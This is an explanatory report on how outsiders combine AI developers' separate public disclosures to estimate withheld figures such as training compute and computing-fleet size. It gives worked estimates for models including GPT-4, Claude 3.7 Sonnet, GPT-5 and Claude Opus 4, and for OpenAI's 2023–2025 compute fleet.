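# What AI Developers' Repeated Disclosures Reveal in Combination

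## How separate disclosures combine

AI developers, the companies that build and train large AI models, publish some facts about their work and withhold others. An outsider can often work out part of what a developer withheld by combining its publications. Suppose a company announces in March that its new model took four times as much computing to train as its old one, but declines to give the amount. In June, in a statement about electricity, it mentions that training the two models took 50 million chip-hours in total (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Neither disclosure alone is enough to calculate the figure for each model, but together they show that the old model took 10 million chip-hours and the new one took 40 million.

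The 40 million figure is correct only if both statements cover the same work. It is too high if the June total includes failed experiments and the March ratio excludes them.

Cumulative disclosure is the total that an outsider can learn from all of a developer's releases taken together. A company adds to it simply by publishing more. The mosaic effect is narrower. It occurs only when someone combines individually harmless items and the combination reveals a withheld fact that no single release contains, such as the 40 million.

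Most research on AI transparency examines whether developers publish enough. For example, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure rules for training data require too little to achieve their stated aims, that enforcement is weak, and that the disclosures do little to change what developers do. No paper published by October 2026 appears to focus on what AI developers' disclosures reveal in combination. The closest, *MosaicLeaks* (2026), applies the mosaic idea to the queries that AI research agents send out.

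### Compute, evaluations and system cards

Many of the figures that outsiders want concern compute, which means both computing power and the amount of calculation a job takes. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. This work consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store decimals. Researchers count these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total used to train it. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten. Regulators also use these counts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act as an example of a trigger for legal coverage.

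Developers also publish test results. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example with a set of programming problems or a series of dangerous requests that it should refuse. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some have promised such reports in advance. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has committed to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deployment for each major release, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Readers can compare each new card with the previous one.

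### The turn towards withholding

OpenAI once published more about how it built its models. For example, it disclosed that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) trace how the documentation became sparser as the models became more widely used, and how the remaining details became scattered across papers, model pages, release notes and system cards.

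The best-known break came with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no further detail on the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

A chart on the next page resembles the invented company's March ratio. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some trained with 10,000 times less compute. So it plotted GPT-4 and the smaller models by training compute, on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. The chart shows each model's compute relative to GPT-4's but gives no absolute amounts. Anyone who learned the absolute amount for one of the smaller models, from any source, could calculate GPT-4's.

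Outsiders tried to estimate the model's size without a disclosed figure. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applies a published rule linking a model's error to its size to the error rates on the chart, and arrives at about 17 trillion parameters. A model of that size would have needed some 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data, roughly 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and the paper finds no clear source for so much text. A second calculation in the paper uses the same chart but assumes that only part of the model works on each token, and arrives at about 1.1 trillion parameters. The roughly fifteenfold difference shows how much such estimates can depend on the estimator's assumptions.

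### Four routes from published to withheld

In the invented example, someone combined two published figures to calculate the one the company had kept secret. Real cases usually need more inputs and produce a range of possible values. For example, *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers from the electrical power they have disclosed. It also draws on financial filings, analysts' estimates and the institute's own study of data centres. Estimates of a single model's training compute follow the same pattern.

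Differencing means subtracting one published figure or document version from another to find what changed between them. Suppose a company says its five training runs cost an average of $10 million, and later says the average for those five and a sixth is $12 million. The six cost $72 million and the five cost $50 million, so the sixth cost $22 million. Readers can also compare a revised system card with the original to see which sentences the developer removed. Differencing can show the size of a change without showing its cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* records that when Anthropic updated its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it published better test scores but did not explain what had produced them.

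Averaging can help outsiders estimate a figure that a company keeps vague. If the company rounds or blurs the same quantity differently in each release, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average of many releases tends to be closer to the truth than a typical single one. Statistical offices that add random noise to their tables have to plan for this. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post that compiles figures on the leading companies, warns that their public statements are unlikely to be false but can be "very imprecise or only selectively reported". Averaging may reduce the imprecision, but it doesn't correct for selective reporting. If an executive mentions only the good months, the average will reflect only those months.

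Readers can draw inferences from an omission even when a developer publishes no new figure. If a developer has reported the same test for three models in a row and drops it for the fourth, some readers will suspect a bad result. They may be wrong, because developers often retire a test once their models have mastered it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation found. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their annual reports, offers three explanations for thin disclosure: the company has not recognised the issue, has chosen not to disclose it, or does not yet find AI material to its business. An omission reveals more when readers had stronger reason to expect the missing item.

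### Who combines, and what developers hold back

Rivals have the most obvious motive. They could use a competitor's training compute to estimate how much it had committed and roughly what matching it would cost. A foreign government might want the same figure to judge how far behind its own industry is. Investors look for costs and growth, and regulators need to know whether a model falls under a rule.

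Independent researchers do much of this work and publish the results, which rivals, governments and the public can all read. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* is a free database of developers' revenue, funding, staff and compute spending, built mainly from company disclosures, executives' statements and press reports. Researchers can also use sources that don't look like disclosures, such as job postings. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the open roles at leading developers and found hints of products that the companies had not announced. For example, an advertisement for an engineer to work on camera software suggests a device with a camera.

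*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four grounds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for removing passages from the published versions of outside reviews of AI developers. A developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

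xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is contesting on trade-secret grounds a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers grew secretive about their data both to gain a competitive edge and to avoid liability. Disclosure also carries a risk of misuse, since a detailed account of how a model passed a dangerous test could help someone repeat the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a format for reporting evaluations in which developers explain how they weigh transparency against security, privacy and misuse.

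*How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce" to protect in their algorithms and model designs. Its evidence is that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This weakens the case for hiding technical methods. The argument applies less to compute totals, which bear on a company's budget and plans, and not at all to how a company guards its models against theft.

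These grounds are easiest to apply to one item at a time. A reviewer can remove a training-compute figure as commercially sensitive. A ratio published in March is harder to catch if it reveals a sensitive figure only when combined with a total published in June, and the person who approves the total may never have seen the ratio.

### What is public now

The most systematic record of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that academic researchers have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for a sufficient disclosure. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.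 The team contacted 23 companies, seven of which submitted reports, and compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest their scores.

The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney scored 14. The group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. The overall average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is not a like-for-like measurement, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter. The scores vary widely by area:

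| Area | Number of indicators | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 5 | 15% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% |
| Compute, energy and emissions | 9 | 26% |
| Impact after release | 7 | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 12 | 31% |
| Release process | 8 | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 69% |
| Safeguards in products and for customers | 5 | 75% |

OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none of the nine compute indicators. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most opaque about the models that probably used the most compute. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, so outsiders have plenty of material on what the models can do. They have very little on what went into the models and have to infer it from other sources.

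Two details in the index show how separate disclosures can combine. First, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but disclosed none in 2025. Its compute score fell, but the old figure is still available because Wan and colleagues reprint it in a footnote. Anyone who learns how a later AI21 model compares with the earlier one can use that figure to estimate the later model's compute. Second, some companies publish the environmental impact of an average exchange with a model, but most do not publish the number of exchanges. A credible usage figure, even one released for marketing, would let readers calculate the total impact.

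The team also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to test how well a machine could gather such material. The agent searched for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, it found information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It did worse when the answer lay deep inside one technical document and better when facts were scattered across many, as the pieces of a mosaic are. It also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove, but the human search had taken weeks of work.

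A developer can also reveal a fact without stating it. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) sorted 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025 by what their developers had revealed about environmental impact. Disclosure was direct if the developer reported energy use or greenhouse gas emissions. It was indirect if the developer published training compute or released the model's parameters, so that outsiders could make an estimate. All other models were classed as having no disclosure. Indirect disclosure is the simplest case of inference from a release, since it needs only one model's documents and some general knowledge about hardware.

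From 2010 to 2018, 17% of the models had indirect disclosure and none had direct disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new models again had neither. Disclosure is even rarer when models are weighted by use. In May 2025, models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. Models with indirect disclosure handled 14%, and those with direct disclosure handled 2%.

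When developers withhold figures, people still estimate them, and the estimates can rest on weak evidence. Luccioni and colleagues trace one widely repeated example. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A 2009 Google blog post had put the energy of an average search at 0.3 watt-hours. Multiplying the two gives 3 watt-hours for a request to ChatGPT. But Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, his remark was about cost, not energy, and the search figure predated modern search methods. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that the team collected in April 2025, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and five called for caution or more transparency.

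## Estimating the training compute of a single model

Few developers publish the training compute of their largest models, so most available figures are outside estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,500 models. Epoch copies the developer's figure if there is one and otherwise estimates the compute from whatever else the developer disclosed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the methods.

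### Counting operations and counting chips

The method Epoch prefers counts the arithmetic. For a language model, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so for these models N includes only the parameters in use.

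Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula is less accurate for small models. Epoch's example is the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It had 213 million parameters and was trained on 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion in all. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers. Looking up a word takes no arithmetic, but the formula counts these parameters as if it did. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, those tables are a tiny share of the total.

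The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = n × t × p × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is the training time in seconds, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster.

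OpenAI said it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). OpenAI didn't give the number format, so Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. It also assumed 30% utilisation. The estimate is therefore 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilisation it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can because developers rarely state their utilisation.

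### Starting from a cost or from test scores

Sometimes a developer mentions only what a model cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the equation that links dollars to FLOP. Rearranged to find the compute, it is:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × p × u

The division gives the number of chip-hours the money could rent, and multiplying by 3,600 converts them to chip-seconds. The remaining terms are the same as in the hardware formula. Epoch used this method for Mistral Large, a model by the French developer Mistral. From the reported cost and the rates of the cloud provider Scaleway, it estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

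If a developer gives no size, hardware or cost, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch's researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute they know. They then read off the compute that matches that model's score on each curve and take the median across all the tests.

This works only if the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models behind the curves. Training techniques improve over time, so a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score, and estimates from the curves are too high. Epoch therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out too late for a fair comparison. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use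 extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: from dollars to FLOP

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 without saying how much compute was used to train it. The company contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, after he published a piece on the new generation of models. According to Mollick's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

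From this, Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Its entry for the model gives no chip price or utilisation, but the values Epoch uses elsewhere for Nvidia's H100 chip give a similar result. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Epoch puts the general rental price at about $2 an hour. At that price, $48 million buys 24 million chip-hours, which gives 24 million × 1.42 × 10¹⁸, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

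Other readings of the same remark give other totals:

| Cost of the run | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $3.00 | 30% | 6.7 million | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| $20 million | $2.00 | 30% | 10 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| $48 million | $2.00 | 40% | 24 million | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| $80 million | $2.00 | 50% | 40 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| $80 million | $1.50 | 50% | 53 million | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |

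Most of the spread comes from the word "few", which could mean anything from $20 million to $80 million and so changes the result fourfold. Varying the price between $1.50 and $3 changes it twofold, and varying utilisation between 30% and 50% changes it by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's other statement, that the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, rules out the highest combinations of cost and utilisation if accurate. That figure is also exactly Epoch's upper limit and a threshold in some laws.

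The calculation also assumes that Anthropic used H100s or something equally cost-effective, that it paid roughly the market price, and that the cost covered only the final run. If the tens of millions included failed runs or salaries, the model's true training compute is lower than the estimate. If Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the true compute is higher, by about 50% given the peak speeds Denain and Wu use.

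Epoch's estimate for the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provides a partial check. Dario Amodei described the two models' costs in nearly the same words, so their costs were apparently similar. Epoch used a different method, estimating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from test scores, and got 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is close to the estimate for the later model. Each estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, so the closeness is partly luck, but a large error in only one of them would probably have made them disagree.

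### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. This was surprising because OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that the company trained the model on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a utilisation of about a third, 25,000 of them perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, which is Epoch's estimate.

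A common claim about GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is that OpenAI used ten times as much compute as for GPT-4 in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger tmychow repeats it in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Tenfold would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the hardware. Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate. At 40% utilisation, the low ends together give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶.

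Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently estimated from test scores. That is about half of the lowest hardware-based total and a ninth of the highest. The hardware-based figures are probably more reliable, and Epoch says it has more evidence about the cluster and the training duration than about the FLOP. But if the lower figure were right, GPT-5 would have needed less than 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to come in below GPT-4.5.

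The next step concerns post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. They then found ways to improve models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten rough because it is based on limited data and varies from test to test.

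That explains how OpenAI could have built a better model with less compute. Epoch infers that it did from the company's circumstances. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and the public had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, time and training problems than OpenAI had. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a 10²⁷ FLOP run, the next step in the old hundredfold pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips he thought OpenAI had.

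Epoch used projections published by *The Information*, a technology news site, to estimate that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI could therefore have afforded a bigger final run, so the spending figures don't directly support the ranking. Epoch infers that the extra money went largely into experiments, and that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

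Any figure for the amount of reinforcement learning in GPT-5 is a guess. Epoch AI had assumed that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the models they started from. Epoch also cites an estimate that compute for this kind of training grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute and grew at that rate for eleven months, post-training would use between five and six times as much compute as pre-training. Even then, a GPT-5 with a tenth of GPT-4.5's pre-training compute would have used only about two-thirds of GPT-4.5's total.

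The ranking is therefore fairly safe against errors about reinforcement learning. It depends more on the size of the pre-training run, and OpenAI has said nothing about that. A smaller model can still take a lot of compute to train, because a developer can train it on far more text than its size requires, and every extra token adds compute. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, as Epoch considers plausible for such models, some people would also count the larger model's compute in GPT-5's total.

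Transformer reports the same ranking, but this is weak confirmation. Its article draws heavily on Epoch's analysis, which the article's author also copy-edited.

### Claude Opus 4 and the confidence labels

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Epoch had no remarks about cost, cluster details or leaks to work from, so it compared the model with others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took a similar amount of compute to GPT-4, at 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 is larger than either Sonnet, so it almost certainly took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and adds that Opus 4 could be comparable to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

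Errors in such a chain multiply. If Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is off by a factor of two, and the step from there to Opus 4 is off by another factor of two in the same direction, the estimate for Opus 4 is off by a factor of four. Comparing it with other companies' models doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 differ by a factor of seven.

Epoch marks the estimate as speculative. Its database has three confidence labels, each of which describes a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

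| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure, or everything needed except utilisation |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | a factor of about 31 either way | Leaks, test scores, or vague statements such as "months" of training |

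A label covers a model's parameter count and dataset size as well as its compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. The compute estimate for a model labeled "speculative" may therefore be better than the label suggests. Applying a factor of 31 literally to Opus 4 would give a range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far wider than the range Epoch gives.

The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses slightly different labels: high-precision, low-precision and speculative. Nine of its 33 models are high-precision. These come from developers such as Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which published sizes and datasets or talked about their clusters, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is in this group because Musk and xAI said so much about its training. Ten models are speculative, and for eight of those Epoch gives no number, only its reasons for thinking they passed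 the threshold.

### How accurate the estimates are

The arithmetic works well when the inputs are known. Epoch calculated from the 2017 transformer's published design that the model had 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million its developers reported. The method's accuracy is harder to judge when inputs are missing. The best test would be a closed model whose developer published the training compute after outsiders had estimated it, but Epoch's list records no such case among the models whose compute Epoch estimated from leaks, costs or scores.

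Epoch did test the route from scores. It took models whose compute it already knew, left out one model or one family at a time, refitted the curves without it, and estimated its compute from its scores:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
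| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10²⁴ FLOP model from a 10²⁶ FLOP one, but often not to determine which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. Epoch names 22 further models that it believes are under 10²⁵ FLOP, but it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it.

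The test probably overstates the method's accuracy. Every model in it has downloadable parameters, and only the largest Llama model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Closed models from the leading companies are bigger and may use techniques that outsiders haven't seen. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model. We should expect this kind of error when a developer has found a way to reach a given score with less compute.

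The closest thing to an outside check on estimates for closed models comes from Inflection AI, then a rival developer, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴. But Inflection had stated that its previous, weaker model, Inflection-2, took 1.0 × 10²⁵. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, and Epoch's figure is at least 16% too low. An error of 16% would be small for an estimate built on a leak. However, Inflection may have relied on the same leaks as everyone else for its knowledge of GPT-4, so the check may not be independent. Inflection-2.5 may also have used less compute than its predecessor and been better because of improved methods.

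### The closed models of 2026

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that Epoch had a compute figure for 44 of the 70 notable new models in its database in 2023. It identifies Grok-3 as the first model Epoch estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If that is roughly right, developers released many of them in 2026, but Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025.

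None of the ten short analyses that Epoch AI published in *Data Insights* between mid-September and mid-November 2026 estimates the training compute of a named model either. They cover subjects such as chip shipments, spending and capabilities, and one ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of capabilities. A chart by Poleg in *Frontier training compute* uses Epoch's database and runs to August 2026, with a warning that recent figures are uncertain and may be revised. But it plots the highest estimate so far, so the line would continue even if no 2026 model had an estimate.

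The shortage is partly due to how little the leading developers disclose. Estimating compute from test scores, which Epoch did when it had nothing else, also no longer suits the leading models. Most of them now reason at length before they answer, and Epoch excludes such models. The curves relating scores to compute rely on open models with known compute, and those models are getting old. The curves also flatten as scores approach 100%, so a difference of one percentage point can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

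Reinforcement learning complicates the other routes. The model has to generate long attempts at each problem, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. Denain and Wu put utilisation in this phase at 5–20% in their main text and at 1–10% in their appendix. At 20% utilisation, the same money buys twenty times as much compute as at 1%. This uncertainty mattered little when post-training was 1% of the total. If post-training is now a large share, even a precise cost figure would leave the compute quite uncertain.

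Outsiders can still calculate how much compute a developer's hardware could supply. In 90 days, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and up to twice that in 8-bit. A developer could have spent all of this on one model, but it may have split the chips between several projects. In autumn 2025, You told Transformer that he did not expect a new 10²⁷ FLOP pre-training run until 2027.

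Stock-market listings may provide better evidence. Denain and Wu could study two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had to publish their spending on research compute before they went public in January 2026. The final training runs of released models accounted for an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu hope to repeat the exercise when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX list their shares. Such a filing would give an upper bound on the company's spending on any one model, though it would not reveal that model's compute.

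## Estimating a company's whole computing fleet and its use

OpenAI withholds the training compute of its largest models, but it has published the electrical capacity of all the computing it uses. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and 1.9 GW is enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. According to Epoch AI, no other leading developer has published such a series.

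### From gigawatts to chips

A fleet's electrical capacity doesn't directly show how much computing it can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch therefore converts the power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert power into a number of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes the mix of chips it added each year matched Nvidia's sales at the time, allowing up to two quarters for installation. Epoch divides the added power among the chip types in that proportion, then divides each type's share by the power one chip needs. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but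 does the work of 2.53 H100s. So 100 megawatts (MW) can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of about 121,000 H100s.

Dividing OpenAI's power by Epoch's estimates gives the watts per H100-equivalent. Subtracting each year's figures from the next gives the same ratio for the newly added chips alone:

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent, whole fleet | Watts per H100-equivalent, added that year |
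|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1,940 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1,550 | 1,410 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1,090 | 960 |

The fleet's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, and its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. The chips added in 2024 needed about as much power per H100-equivalent as H100s do, while those added in 2025 needed about 830 watts, which is between the figures for the H100 and the GB200. Epoch calculated the H100-equivalents from the power figures and Nvidia's sales, so these ratios reflect its assumption about the mix of chips and are not independent evidence of what OpenAI rented. If OpenAI got Blackwell chips sooner than other customers did, its fleet had more computing capacity than the table shows, and these ratios would not show it.

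Epoch's 90% interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents. The interval is wide partly because Friar didn't say what the gigawatt figures include. Epoch thinks they cover only the computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other overheads, in which case the fleet was equivalent to just over 1 million H100s. Friar also gave the figures by year without a date, and Epoch reads them as year-end values. They probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could increase the total by up to a quarter.

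A second calculation starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch uses rental prices to convert this spending to chips and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. For the end of 2024 it gets 506,000, about a third more than the power method. The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement for 2025 is good evidence that the estimate is roughly right.

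Friar published the power figures to argue that revenue follows compute. She set them beside annualised revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion, which is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. Using that ratio to estimate capacity from a later revenue figure is risky because such ratios can change quickly. At Anthropic, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

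### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. *The Information* and *The New York Times* reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was amortised, meaning that it covered only one year's share of a larger bill that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed a two-year spread, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total $6.8 billion.

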